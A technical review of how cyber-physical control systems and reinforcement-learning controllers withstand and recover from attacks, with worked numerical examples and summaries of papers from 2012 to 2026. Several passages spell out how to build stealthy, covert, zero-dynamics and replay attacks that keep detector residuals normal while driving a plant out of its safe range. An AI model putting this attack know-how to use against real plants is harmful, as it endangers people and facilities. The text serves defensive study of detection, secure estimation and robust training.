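Many plants may change slowly enough for recovery to be easy. *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2015) argues that many physical systems can tolerate a short outage, even under attack, and proposes guaranteeing recovery within a fixed time. *Bounded-time recovery for distributed real-time systems* (Gandhi, Roth and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea for computers that crash. The system it describes can produce wrong outputs for a short period, but it avoids the massive redundancy needed to hide every fault.

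A designer can also calculate how much time inertia provides. In one method covered by Lu and colleagues, the controller computes an interval during which the plant will stay in its stable region whatever the attacker does. It then schedules each restart within an interval long enough for the restart to finish. Losing control can even be harmless for a while, as in the cruise-control study, where the car slows down by itself when its controller is off.

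This is a good objection to any general claim that recovery comes too late. Whether it does depends on how long recovery takes compared with how long the defender has, and a slow plant with fast automatic recovery can have plenty of time to spare. But if each step of the example plant lasted an hour, the defender would have two hours, which is ample for software but perhaps not for people. Cardenas, in *Request for Information on the National Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience Plan*, writes that human response can take hours or even days. Pressure in a chemical reactor could cause an explosion before an analyst understood what was happening. Automatic recovery is faster, but he notes that designers must still choose safe targets in advance, and that it fails if those targets are not safe at the time.

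Attackers can also use up the time that inertia provides. The water tank responded slowly enough for its normal recovery procedure to work until the attacker brought the water close to the alarm level and then filled the tank at full speed. In a coupled system, several attacks use up the same margin, as the sum of ρ_i T_i shows.

Repeated attacks may be the most serious problem, because a plant usually takes longer to return to its normal state than to regain control. Suppose the example plant regains control at a state of 3.64 after two lost steps, and the push of 1 continues. It then takes five steps of the best possible control to bring the state below 1.94, where the plant could survive the same attack again. If the second attack comes after only two steps, the state is still 3.04, and two more lost steps take it to 4.65 and then 6.58, which is too far to recover, although the plant would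 have survived either attack alone.

*GeoShield* (2025), a recovery scheme for systems spread over distant sites, guarantees a return to a safe state within a fixed time after one fault, but recovery from F faults can take up to F times as long. An attacker who controls three machines and triggers a fault in each in turn could stretch a bound of 2 seconds to 6.

Both timing frameworks assume a minimum gap between attacks, and Garg and colleagues assume that the gap and the maximum length of an attack are known. An attacker has no reason to keep to these limits, so the defender has to enforce them, for instance by cutting off remote access after the first alarm or by blocking the input that caused the last crash. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker has another way in.

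### Where the margin comes from

The designer has to provide the margin c before any attack. In the example plant, the rule u = −1.2x keeps the state within 1 of its target, which leaves two steps to recover when the attacker sets the command to 0. The gentler rule u = −0.7x copes better with delayed commands, but under it a steady push can move the state towards 2, which leaves only one step to recover. Raising the actuator's limit from 2 to 2.2 would move the point of no return from 5 to 6 and add a third step under u = −1.2x. However, an attacker who can send commands could also use the stronger actuator.

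The margin restricts the plant in normal operation. With c = 5, the average temperature of the heated rooms has to stay between about 16.4 and 18.6°C, less than half the permitted range. The car with BFT++ has to follow at 2.8 instead of 2.

Keeping the plant inside its margin despite ordinary disturbances is a robust control problem. The loss rate ρ_i is also a worst-case bound over every command the actuator can carry out. A guarantee of timely recovery therefore includes a robust guarantee and can fail in the same way, because an unexpectedly large disturbance can use up the margin before the attack begins. The basic version of Garg and colleagues' method further requires that the actuators the attacker cannot reach be able to keep the plant in the inner region whatever the other actuators do.

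Recovery is still useful because the margin then has to cover hostile commands only until control returns, whereas a purely robust design has to withstand them for as long as they last. No controller could protect the example plant from an attacker who permanently held its actuator, but the plant can survive one hostile step from any state within 1.67 of its target. Garg and colleagues turned to detection and recovery because their earlier controller, which assumed the system could be under attack at all times, was too conservative.

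## Attacks that hide the error from the controller

Recovery cannot start until something detects the attack. If the attacker keeps the residual within its normal range, no alarm sounds, and the speed of the later recovery steps does not matter. The second premise of the argument by Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues is that an attacker can hide the error in this way.

### A false reading that looks normal

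Suppose the example plant, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k), runs with no disturbance, and the controller sets u to −0.7 times the reading. The attacker can add a bias to the only sensor. The observer described earlier predicts that each reading will be half the previous one, because 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. The alarm still sounds only if the reading differs from this prediction by more than 1.

| Step | Bias | True state | Reading | Residual |
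|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2.2 | 0.7 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 1.89 | −1.11 | −0.36 |
| 4 | −3 | 3.05 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 5 | −3 | 3.62 | 0.62 | 0.6 |
| Much later | −3 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

At step 1 the sensor gives the same reading as it would after an ordinary push of −1, so the controller pushes the state up. The attacker then increases the bias, and the controller keeps pushing. The true state settles at 4.2 while the sensor reads 1.2, and the alarm never sounds.

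The robust guarantee that the rule u = −0.7x keeps the state within 2 of its target also fails, because the proof assumed an accurate sensor. Treating the attack as a disturbance does not restore the guarantee. A sensor bias of −3 changes each command by 2.1, which is more than twice the stated disturbance bound of 1, and no controller for this plant can contain a worst-case disturbance above about 1.67.

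This attacker stopped the bias at −3. If the bias instead grows as fast as it can without triggering the alarm (−1, −2.2, −3.64, −5.37 and so on), the state passes 6 at step 6, while the reading stays between −2 and 0, as it might in normal operation.

A detector designed on the assumption that disturbances average out to zero might flag a long run of residuals at −1. The attacker can avoid this by starting with a bias of −1 and increasing its size by 20% a step, the rate at which the plant's own deviations grow. Every residual after the first is then 0. The reading goes from −1 to −0.5 to −0.25, as if the plant were recovering from a single disturbance, while the true state drifts away and passes 6 at step 11. No analysis of the commands and readings can expose this attack, because an uncompromised sensor would have produced the same data after one ordinary disturbance.

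### What makes an attack undetectable

Anand and colleagues define a stealthy attack as one that stays below the detector's alarm threshold. They list several common alarm rules, and an attack that evades one may trigger another. Some researchers also allow for an attacker who accepts a small risk of crossing the threshold.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, give a definition that does not depend on the detector. An attack is undetectable if the data available to the defender are identical to what they would have been without it. Let a_u be what the attacker adds to the commands, a_y what the attacker adds to the readings, and G the plant's response to commands. For a defender at the control station, the attack is undetectable exactly when

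a_y = −G a_u

The attacker subtracts from the readings whatever the altered commands add to them. By this strict test, the sensor biases above are merely stealthy, because they leave at least one unusual residual and go unnoticed only if it can be attributed to ordinary disturbances.

In a covert attack, the attacker alters the commands and directly subtracts the effect from the sensor readings. Suppose the attacker adds 0.5 to every command in the example plant. The true state deviates from its correct value by 0.5, 1.1, 1.82 and so on, passing 6 at the seventh step. The attacker subtracts the same numbers from the readings, so the control station receives the readings of a healthy plant at 0. The attacker needs a good model of the plant and access to both the commands and the readings. Anand and colleagues note that much of the literature assumes an attacker can reach only one of the two,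 which simplifies the analysis but rules out this attack.

In a zero-dynamics attack, the attacker alters the commands in a combination that does not change the sensor readings, so G a_u is zero and no readings need to be falsified. For example, if a scale weighs two tanks together, an attacker can fill one and drain the other at the same rate without changing the total weight, until the first tank overflows.

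A replay attack works well against a controller like the one in the example, because the controller computes the same commands from the recorded readings as it did when they were live. The predictions are therefore the same, and so are the residuals, which were normal when the readings were recorded. The residuals might jump only at the switch from live to recorded data, so the attacker has to choose a moment when the two roughly match. Li and colleagues cite their earlier proof that covert, zero-dynamics and replay attacks are all special cases of the same condition.

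### Hidden at the control station, visible at the plant

The condition above applies to a defender who sees the commands the control station sent and the readings it received. A computer at the plant instead has access to the commands that arrived and the readings before they crossed the network. Li and colleagues prove that any attack that changes the plant's behaviour leaves a trace in the data available at the plant.

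The usual residual would still not detect the attack. With a bias of −3, the controller's rule becomes u = −0.7(x − 3), which in effect gives the plant a different target. The plant responds to these commands as the model predicts, so the prediction error stays normal. The plant-side computer has to instead compare the command with the one the control rule would give for the true reading. Li and colleagues call this difference the input residual. In the bias attack, the true state at step 1 is 0, so the command should be 0, but the plant receives +0.7. A detector at the plant could raise the alarm immediately, five steps before the fastest version of the attack takes the state past 6.

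The two residuals also help distinguish attacks from faults, which Barbeau and colleagues warned can have almost the same symptoms. In an earlier paper, Li and colleagues argue that this similarity is less of an obstacle than people think, because at the plant a fault shows up in the usual residual and a network attack shows up in the input residual.

All of this assumes that the attacker is on the network between the plant and the control station. An attacker who physically manipulates the sensor, for instance by heating a thermometer, gives both the plant-side computer and the control station the same false reading.

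Attackers can also do the reverse and make errors appear where there are none. The 2026 paper describes false data that leave the plant's behaviour unchanged but disturb the fault diagnosis at the control station. The many false alarms that result can reduce production, and can worsen performance if they trigger a fault-tolerant controller unnecessarily.

### How many honest sensors are needed

Extra sensors are the most obvious defence, because an attacker who controls only some of them has to make their readings agree with the rest. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the founding result on how many sensors a plant needs. In its model, the attacker controls at most s sensors, which stay the same throughout, and can make the false data arbitrarily large.

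Their condition is that any difference between two possible states must eventually show up on more than 2s sensors. To see why, suppose that states A and B differ on only 2s sensors, and that half of those sensors show what A would produce and the other half what B would produce. Either state could then be the true one, with s false sensors in each case, and the remaining sensors cannot distinguish A from B because they read the same for both. If the difference shows up on more than 2s sensors, this attack fails. At most s sensors can be false under each explanation, so at least one sensor that registers the difference would have to be correct under both, which is impossible.

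Only sensors that register the difference between two states help tell them apart, so the total number of sensors can be misleading. For example, if a cart's state is its position and speed, a speedometer gives the same readings when the cart starts a metre further along. Protecting the position against one false sensor therefore takes three position sensors, and extra speedometers would not help.

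If the plant and its sensors meet the condition, the defender can recover the true state from a short history of readings. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) also describes what happens when the plant and sensors do not meet it. A plant is observable if its readings over time determine its state.

| The plant stays observable after the loss of | States that fit the data |
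|---|---|
| Any 2s sensors | Only the true one |
| Any s sensors, but not any 2s | A finite number |
| Fewer than s sensors in some cases | Possibly infinitely many |

Suppose three sensors measure the same level, at most one is false, and they read 4.2, 4.2 and 1.2. The level must be 4.2, because 1.2 would require two false sensors. With only two sensors, reading 4.2 and 1.2, either could be the false one, and the readings don't show which. With one sensor, which may be false, the level could be anything.

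The answer also depends on choosing s correctly. If the attacker controls two of the three sensors and makes both read 1.2, a defender who assumed s = 1 will be certain that the level is 1.2. With s = 2, the defender would at least know that 4.2 is also possible.

Fawzi and colleagues show that no plant can tolerate false data from half or more of its sensors, and that almost every combination of plant and sensors can tolerate it from any number below half. Collecting readings for more steps than the plant has state variables does not raise the number it can tolerate. If a plant tolerates fewer false sensors than this limit allows, designers can sometimes raise the number without adding sensors by using a local control loop that attackers cannot reach. The loop changes how the plant behaves, and so what each sensor measures over time.

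Finding the state can still take too long, because the direct method tries every possible set of false sensors. There are 462 sets for five false sensors out of 11, and about 30 million for ten out of 30. Fawzi and colleagues replace this search with a much faster calculation that minimises the total size of the disagreements instead of the number of sensors that disagree. For readings of 4.2, 4.2 and 1.2, it gives the right answer, 4.2. But if the third sensor measures five times the level and reads 6, which also implies a level of 1.2, its disagreement is five times as large. The faster method then gives 1.2, although the direct method would still find 4.2.

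### Making a hidden attack visible

A controller can test whether sensor readings are live by adding a small random signal, known as a watermark, to its commands. A recording will show the effect of an old watermark instead of the latest one.

Suppose the controller in the example randomly adds +0.3 or −0.3 to each command and includes this watermark in its predictions. During a replay, the old and new watermarks differ by 0.6 half the time. If ordinary disturbances are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the residual exceeds 1 at about 15% of steps, so the alarm sounds after about seven steps on average. That is rather late, because a replay combined with a steady push took the state past 6 at the fourth step. Increasing the watermark to ±0.5 would cut the average to four steps, but the watermark acts as an additional disturbance, so the range in which the controller can hold the state would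 grow from ±2 to ±3.

To avoid this drawback, Li and colleagues suggest that the control station add the watermark to the command and that a computer at the plant remove it before the command reaches the actuator. The detector, also at the plant, checks the input residual.

An ordinary watermark does not help detect a covert attack. The attacker subtracts only the effect of its own changes to the commands, so the watermark's effect reaches the control station unchanged, even if the attacker does not know there is a watermark. An ordinary watermark also does not help detect a bias added to a live reading, because the bias leaves the watermark's effect in place.

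A more thorough change is to send different data. In the 2024 design by Li and colleagues, the plant sends a mixture of the usual residual and the input residual instead of its raw readings. The mixture needs no more network capacity than the readings, and an eavesdropper learns less about the process. The control station sends corrections, and a basic controller at the plant keeps the process running if communication fails.

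This makes a hidden attack harder, but still possible according to the paper's equations. An attacker who alters the commands and knows how the plant mixes the two residuals can cancel the attack's trace in the transmitted data. Li and colleagues therefore suggest switching between several settings on a secret schedule. They also propose detectors that monitor the plant's performance, though these can react only after performance declines.

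### Reducing what a hidden attack can do

A designer can try to limit the damage from attacks that remain hidden. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the controller to use different sensor readings, since a controller can often compute the same command from more than one set of readings. In a plant where one tank drains into another, for example, the level of the upper tank carries information about how the lower one will change, so a controller can use both levels without needing two sensors on the same tank. The rewritten controller behaves exactly like the original when there are no attacks or disturbances, but it can reduce the influence of a false reading during an attack.

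They tested this in a simulation of four connected tanks, using a standard controller that relies on the levels of the two lower tanks. For each set of attacked sensors, they calculated a region containing every state that a stealthy attacker could cause, then chose the version of the controller that made this region smallest.

| Attacked sensors | Size of region, original controller | Size of region, rewritten controller | Reduction |
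|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 1 | 85,360 | 75,785 | 11% |
| Tank 4 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1% |
| Tanks 1 and 4 | 85,365 | 75,793 | 11% |
| Tanks 2 and 4 | 561,965 | 477,978 | 15% |
| All four | 1,326,004 | 1,115,141 | 16% |

The measure of size adds up squared distances, so these reductions of 11 to 16% bring the edge of the region only about 6 to 8% closer. The attack on tank 4's sensor hardly matters in either case, because the original controller does not use that sensor. In a simulated attack on tank 1's sensor, the rewritten controller kept the levels in tanks 1 and 4 closer to normal, but let those in tanks 2 and 3 stray somewhat further.

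The method works without an alarm for as long as the attack lasts. But it minimises the size of the region without checking whether the region fits inside the safe set. Huisman and colleagues leave that check to future work. The method also requires the hidden error to stay bounded, so either the plant must be stable on its own, as the tanks are, or the uncompromised sensors must reveal every way the plant can drift. The example plant, with its single false sensor, meets neither condition.

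### A command that is safe for every plausible state

Tan, Ong and colleagues assume that at most s sensors are false, without trying to identify them. Their controller picks the command closest to the intended one from those that are safe for every state that fits the data under this assumption. They express safety with a barrier function, as in the filters described earlier.

If two sensors on the example plant read 4.2 and 1.2, the controller can keep the state within ±5 without knowing which sensor is right, even with a push of up to 1. It can send −1.04, which limits the next state to 5 if the true state is 4.2 and is harmless if the true state is 1.2. A controller that relied on the second sensor would send −0.84. If the true state were 4.2, the next state could then reach 5.2, where recovery can no longer be guaranteed.

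This applies robust control to a detection problem. The possible sets of false sensors replace the possible disturbances, so the bound is on the number of false sensors. The controller has no alarm for the attacker to evade, and perfectly consistent false readings only add one more state to the list of possible states.

The difficulty is computing the list in time. Tan, Ong and colleagues compare three methods on randomly generated systems, with no measurement noise:

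- The direct method tries every set of possible false sensors, and its computing time rises steeply with the number of sensors.
- An improved method splits the plant's motion into independent parts, finds the plausible values of each part, and then checks which combinations are possible. It generally copes better with many sensors, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of parts. With two plausible values for each of 20 parts, there are about a million combinations.
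- The fast method skips the combinations. It takes the worst value for each part and adds them up, even if they could never occur together. For the same 20 parts, it looks at only 40 values.

The fast method is more cautious than necessary because it also guards against impossible states. In one simulation, an attacker controlled five of 11 sensors on an unstable plant with four state variables. The intended commands took the plant out of its safe region, while all three methods kept it inside. The first two methods produced identical paths because both compute the exact list. The fast method kept the plant further from the edge and changed the intended commands by a larger but comparable amount. As a compromise, designers can check combinations for some of the parts and take the worst case for the others.

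The guarantee holds only while some command is safe for every state on the list. If the two sensors had read 4.2 and −4.2, no command would have been safe for both states, because one would have needed a command of −1.04 or lower and the other +1.04 or higher.

On an unstable plant, the candidates also move apart. Both respond to the same command, so the command cannot change the gap between them, which starts at 3 (from 1.2 to 4.2) and grows by 20% at every step, even without disturbances. At the eighth step it reaches 12.9, wider than the safe set from −6 to 6, so no command can keep both candidates inside. This fits a result by Fawzi and colleagues, who found that stabilising a plant despite sensor attacks and estimating its state despite them are in some sense the same problem. On a stable plant the gap would shrink, and the controller might never need to identify the false sensor. On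 the example plant the controller has seven steps to identify it, perhaps by using a third sensor or having someone inspect the plant.

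## Learned controllers: whether they can recover and whether they can be made robust

Most of the defences so far rely on a control rule that an engineer can write down and check, which a trained neural network does not provide. Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues claim that neural-network controllers recover badly once an attack has pushed the plant off course, and that training can make them robust.

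### Why recovery may be hard

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the rule that turns a state into a command. Training adjusts the policy using the states that come up during practice, and once the policy performs well, those are mostly good states. An attack may leave the plant in a state that rarely came up in training, where the policy's command is an extrapolation. A bad command then leads to an even less familiar state, and the errors compound. This seems to be what Tan and colleagues mean when they call these algorithms "inherently trajectory-driven".

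The example plant, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k), shows how this could happen. Suppose training produced only states between −1 and 1. The policy learned u = −1.2x there and never needed a command larger than 1.2 in magnitude, so assume its output levels off at that magnitude outside the range. If an attacker blocks a single command while the state is 1 and the disturbance w(k) stays at its worst-case value of 1, the state rises to 2.2.

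| Steps after control returns | Learned policy | Hand-written rule u = −1.2x, limited to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2.44 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 2.73 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.49 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 6.16 | 1.00 |

The two controllers are identical between −1 and 1, so a test in normal operation could not distinguish them. But the learned one loses control of the plant after a disruption that the other corrects in two steps.

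A learned policy can avoid this. If the training runs had started from states all the way out to ±5, the policy could have learned to use the full command of 2. Covering the whole recoverable region is easy with one state variable, but with dozens the region is too large to cover thoroughly, and often nobody knows where its edge is. How well the premise holds therefore depends mostly on how much of that region the training covered.

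Other researchers have similar worries. Bernstein (2024), in *Research Directions for Resilient Control of Cyber-Physical Systems*, argues that no amount of prior training can prepare a controller for changes that have never occurred. He proposes "fast, targeted learning" to update the few details that matter most for control while the system is running. Bulusu lists learned control without stability guarantees as one of four structural gaps in the field. These are expert judgements, not measurements. Bernstein's objection also counts against adversarial training, the remedy that Tan and colleagues prefer, because it is a form of prior training.

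The 2020 paper's own survey of earlier work includes a partial counterexample. Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (Sarkar also co-wrote the 2020 paper) built a learned controller with two policies, one for normal conditions and one for corrupted observations. A third learned component switches between them by comparing how well each is likely to perform. Apparently, a policy that cannot recover can be paired with one that was trained to do so.

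### Controllers tuned for recovery

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional controller that reinforcement learning retunes at every step. In one version, the learned part adjusts the three gains of a PID controller, which responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. In the other, it adjusts two weights in a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead. Fixed bounds on the gains and weights limit the harm a strange network output can do.

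The simulated plant has one state variable and a varying response speed. Its network link adds noise, loses data and delays signals by up to two sampling periods. The attacks inject false data (a growing bias), amplify the noise, or deny service by freezing the last reading.

Garcés and colleagues compare four rewards, where e is the error, I is the accumulated error, and the Greek letters are positive constants. Every reward also penalizes large or abrupt commands.

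| Reward | Main term at step k | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov | κ(V(k−1) − V(k)), where V = e² + λI² | Best recovery, with low error |
| Exponential | −(exp(α\|e\|) − 1) | Close behind |
| Progressive | κ(e(k−1)² − e(k)²) | Learns quickly but recovers less well |
| Linear | −α\|e\| | Slower recovery and larger lasting error |

The best reward, the Lyapunov reward, takes its name from a standard test of stability, in which an engineer looks for a quantity V that falls as the plant returns to its target. If later rewards are not discounted, the progressive reward adds up over a whole run to the first squared error minus the last, so it does not penalize a large excursion in the middle. The Lyapunov reward includes the accumulated error, which usually retains some trace of the excursion, and this may partly explain its better results.

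The retuned predictive controller recovered better than the retuned PID controller but took longer to train. Both had a lower average error than the conventional controllers in the comparison. No single controller was the most resilient, was the most accurate and needed the least computation.

This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. With ordinary settings the plant is stable on its own and returns towards rest even if the controller does nothing, so the runaway that Tan and colleagues fear can hardly start. One of the resilience measures is also odd. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error after recovery to that before the attack, so a controller that returns exactly to its earlier error scores 0, and one that ends with a quarter of its earlier squared error scores 0.75. A high score may therefore partly reflect a controller that was still settling when the attack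 began. Garcés and colleagues leave a proof of stability to future work.

Another approach is to repair the observations so that the policy never receives unfamiliar ones. *MDRC* (2026) does this for traffic signals, without assuming that the defender knows the true state or the type of attack. However, it relies on a separate detector to start the repair, and its threat model includes corruptions that are hard to distinguish from ordinary sensor noise. The repair also has to come early, because once traffic has built up into an unusual pattern, even accurate observations will be unfamiliar to the policy.

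### Training a policy against an attacker

Adversarial training aims to make recovery less necessary. Tan and colleagues write the problem as

max over θ of E[ min over δ in B of R(s, a + δ) ]

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, s is the state, a is the policy's command, δ is the attacker's change to it, B is the set of changes within the budget, and R is the reward. E averages over the states and commands that come up. This is the game of robust control with a reward in place of a cost. A neural network is too complicated for an exact solution, so the algorithm improves both sides in small steps:

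1. From the current state, the policy produces a bell-shaped distribution of commands, and the program draws one at random.
2. A simulated attacker who knows the whole policy shifts this command towards ones that the policy makes less likely. It stops when further shifts hardly change anything.
3. The program cuts the total change down to the budget.
4. The simulator carries out the altered command and returns a reward and the next state.
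5. At intervals, an ordinary learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the policy to earn more reward despite the alterations.

The second step is a shortcut, because the simulated attacker has no access to the reward function and cannot compute which change reduces the reward most, as the formula requires. Instead, it uses a command's improbability under the policy as a stand-in for harm, on the assumption that a well-trained policy rarely issues bad commands. The least probable command may not be the most harmful, and an improbable command can even be harmless.

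The method also takes a lot of computing, because every training step includes a search for an attack. In their survey of attacks and defences, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite this as an obstacle where computing resources are limited. They also cite evidence that more sophisticated attacks can still defeat networks with state-of-the-art defences.

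### The lunar-lander experiment of 2020

Tan and colleagues tested their algorithm on Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a small craft must land on a pad. The state has eight values, including position, speed, angle and whether each leg is touching the ground. The controller gives two commands, each between −1 and 1. One controls the main engine, which is off at 0 or below and runs at 50 to 100% power above 0. The other controls the side engines.

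The attack budget was 1, which capped the sum of the sizes of the two changes in an l1 attack and the sum of their squares in an l2 attack. Tan and colleagues trained seven agents for each type of attack over 15,000 episodes (landing attempts), with an attack at every step. Rewards levelled off after about 4,500 episodes under l1 attacks and 9,000 under l2 attacks. The researchers attribute the difference to the way l2 attacks spread across both commands. The l2 budget is also larger, because it permits every l1 attack and some others, such as changing both commands by 0.7 at once.

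Scores from 2.5 to 3 meant that the craft landed and switched off its engines. Scores from 1 to 2.5 meant that it landed but left them running, and scores below 1 meant that it crashed or flew out of the frame. Tan and colleagues give averages and standard deviations but no count of crashes. The last column of the table therefore bounds the share of episodes below 1 from those two figures, using Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution.

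| Training | Test | Average reward | Standard deviation | Share of episodes below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No attack | 2.21 | 0.74 | At most 27% |
| Ordinary | l1 attack | 0.74 | 1.33 | At least 4% |
| Ordinary | l2 attack | 0.60 | 1.10 | At least 12% |
| Against l1 attacks | No attack | 2.21 | 0.54 | At most 17% |
| Against l1 attacks | l1 attack | 2.39 | 0.47 | At most 10% |
| Against l2 attacks | No attack | 1.74 | 0.63 | At most 42% |
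| Against l2 attacks | l2 attack | 2.00 | 0.61 | At most 27% |

The attacks clearly hurt the ordinary agent, and adversarial training helped. Tan and colleagues observed many scores between 1 and 1.5, where the craft had landed but its engines were still on, and a long tail of very bad episodes, so the average of 0.74 does not mean that most landings ended in a crash.

Both robust agents did better under attack than without it. They had trained under attack at every step, so conditions without attacks were unfamiliar to them. This fits the third premise fairly well, since these policies too did best in the conditions they had practised. It also suggests that they had partly adapted to one particular attack.

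A much worse attack was probably possible within the same budget. A change of 1 can turn a command for full power into 0, which switches the main engine off. If the craft's own commands cannot exceed 1, an attacker could keep the engine off for the whole descent, and presumably no policy could then land. The robust agents landed because the simulated attacker searched for improbable commands and did not find this strategy.

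Tan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a small simulated controller can learn to withstand a known attack on its actuators. The test attacks used the same method and budget as the training attacks, and the paper leaves other attack models to future work. The experiment does not compare robustness with resilience, and no agent in it detected an attack and recovered.

### Attackers who plan ahead

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, train against a stronger opponent, who can change each command by up to a limit ε between 0.1 and 0.3. Such an attacker might do little damage now in order to cause a fall later. They represent this with a value Q_adv, the total reward to expect after command a in state s if the attacker does the worst possible thing from the next step on:

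Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next command, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Because Q_adv is on both sides of the equation, the minimum at each step includes the effect of all later attacks. The policy learns from a mixture of this value and the ordinary one, which doesn't include attacks.

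The method was tested on simulated walking and running robots, among other tasks. The table gives average rewards for Walker2d, a two-legged robot with six motors. The short-sighted attacker minimises the ordinary value, as if no more attacks would follow.

| Training | No attack | Random changes | Short-sighted attacker | Planning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,324 | 4,283 | 2,511 | 1,319 |
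| With random noise | 4,366 | 4,393 | 2,621 | 899 |
| Against the short-sighted attacker | 3,993 | 3,822 | 2,501 | 1,415 |
| Against the planning attacker | 4,705 | 4,650 | 3,291 | 1,936 |

The robot trained with random noise seems completely robust when it is tested with random noise, but against the planning attacker it loses 79% of its reward, more than a robot with ordinary training loses. Testing against one attack gives only an upper limit on the reward under the worst attack, and someone may find a stronger attack that lowers that limit.

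The new method gave the best results in every column and, unlike the l2 training of 2020, did not reduce performance without attacks. Under the planning attacker, it improved on the best alternative by 37%, but the robot still lost 59% of its reward. Nie and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their algorithm converges to the best policy against the worst attacker. The practical version estimates Q_adv with a neural network and finds the minimum only approximately, so the proof does not guarantee any score for the trained robot.

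### Attacks that adapt to the state

A policy learns little if the simulated attacker is too weak, and if the attacker is too strong, every attempt fails and the policy has nothing to learn from. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues argue in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the right strength depends on the state. In their example, an agent in open country can lose nearly all its sensor information for a moment and still recover, but the same loss on a narrow bridge makes crossing almost impossible.

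They therefore limit the attack at each state so that a policy adapted to it could still earn at least

Q_worst + α(Q_normal − Q_worst)

where Q_normal is the best achievable reward without an attack, Q_worst is the best achievable under the strongest attack, and α lies between 0 and 1. If these rewards are 100 and 20, and α is 0.6, the attack must leave at least 68 within reach. In practice a neural network estimates these values and picks the attack strength.

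The tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 sensor readings and six motors, and the attacks altered the readings. Schott and colleagues started with a trained policy and trained it for another 30 million steps, with three runs per setting. Training at one fixed attack strength produced policies that did well near that strength and worse at others, which is consistent with the lunar lander results. Varying the strength at random helped. Adapting it to the state, with α at 0.6, gave higher rewards at every attack strength tested and without an attack.

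If there is a detour around the bridge, a good policy should take it, and Schott and colleagues want training to encourage this. If crossing is unavoidable, they have to weaken the simulated attack on the bridge or training fails. The policy may then learn to cross under mild attacks, but a real attacker has no reason to hold back there, so the policy remains exposed to a strong attack where a fall is most likely. The designer then needs a wider bridge, much as the example plant needed a stronger actuator.

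### Observation attacks on "safe" policies

Some methods, known as safe reinforcement learning, train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average safety cost below a limit. The cost might be the number of steps per episode in which a car speeds. The limit applies to the average cost under normal conditions, not under attack.

In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked safe reinforcement learning policies by slightly altering their observations, without access to the policies' internal workings. They tested the attacks on four simulated tasks with cars and drones, a driving simulator and a small real robot. In the driving simulator, the average number of speeding steps per episode rose from 0.01 to about 12, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to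 246.7. On one drone task, stronger attacks raised both the reward and the number of unsafe steps. An operator who monitored only the reward would have missed the problem or even taken it for an improvement.

The real robot drove around an indoor track using a camera. The attack altered the robot's processed observations, as an intruder in its perception software might. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, compared with none of 20 without an attack and none of five with random changes of the same size.

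Fan and colleagues then tested hardened policies. Three versions of adversarial training gave mixed results. Regularisation, which penalises a policy during training if a small change in the observation changes its command, worked better. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per episode, in episodes of up to 300 steps.

| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
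| Safe training only | 97 | 43 | 66 |
| With adversarial training | 65–72 | 29–47 | 108–259 |
| With the best regularisation | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

On DroneRun, all three adversarially trained policies were less safe under this attack than the undefended policy. On CarCircle, adversarial training had greatly reduced the harm from random changes, so here too a weak test would have overstated its protection. Regularisation protected policies but reduced their performance. Fan and colleagues report a reward of 553 for regularised training on DroneRun without an attack, compared with 1,137 for the undefended policy, and they excluded one regularised policy because it earned almost no reward.

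A simpler defence also did well. On another car task, policies from a training method that produced slower driving had no unsafe steps under small and medium attacks, but earned 7 to 15% less reward. Slower driving left them a larger safety margin. Recovery needs that margin too, so driving more slowly would also help a resilient design.

### Proofs that cover every attack in a set

A certificate gives a lower bound on the reward under every attack in a stated set, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The worst-case reward lies between this bound and the reward under the strongest attack tested so far.

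Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, obtain such limits by deliberately adding random noise to the observations before the policy receives them. If the attacker's change is small compared with the noise, almost any noisy observation could also have come from the true state. The attack then cannot change the odds of any outcome by much, however strangely the network behaves. For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ and an attack of size ε, the probability of any event changes by at most

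2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. For Lunar Lander, Li, Panda and Xiang use noise of 0.05. Suppose for simplicity that the reward runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.9 without an attack:

| Size of attack | Largest change in any probability | Guaranteed average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
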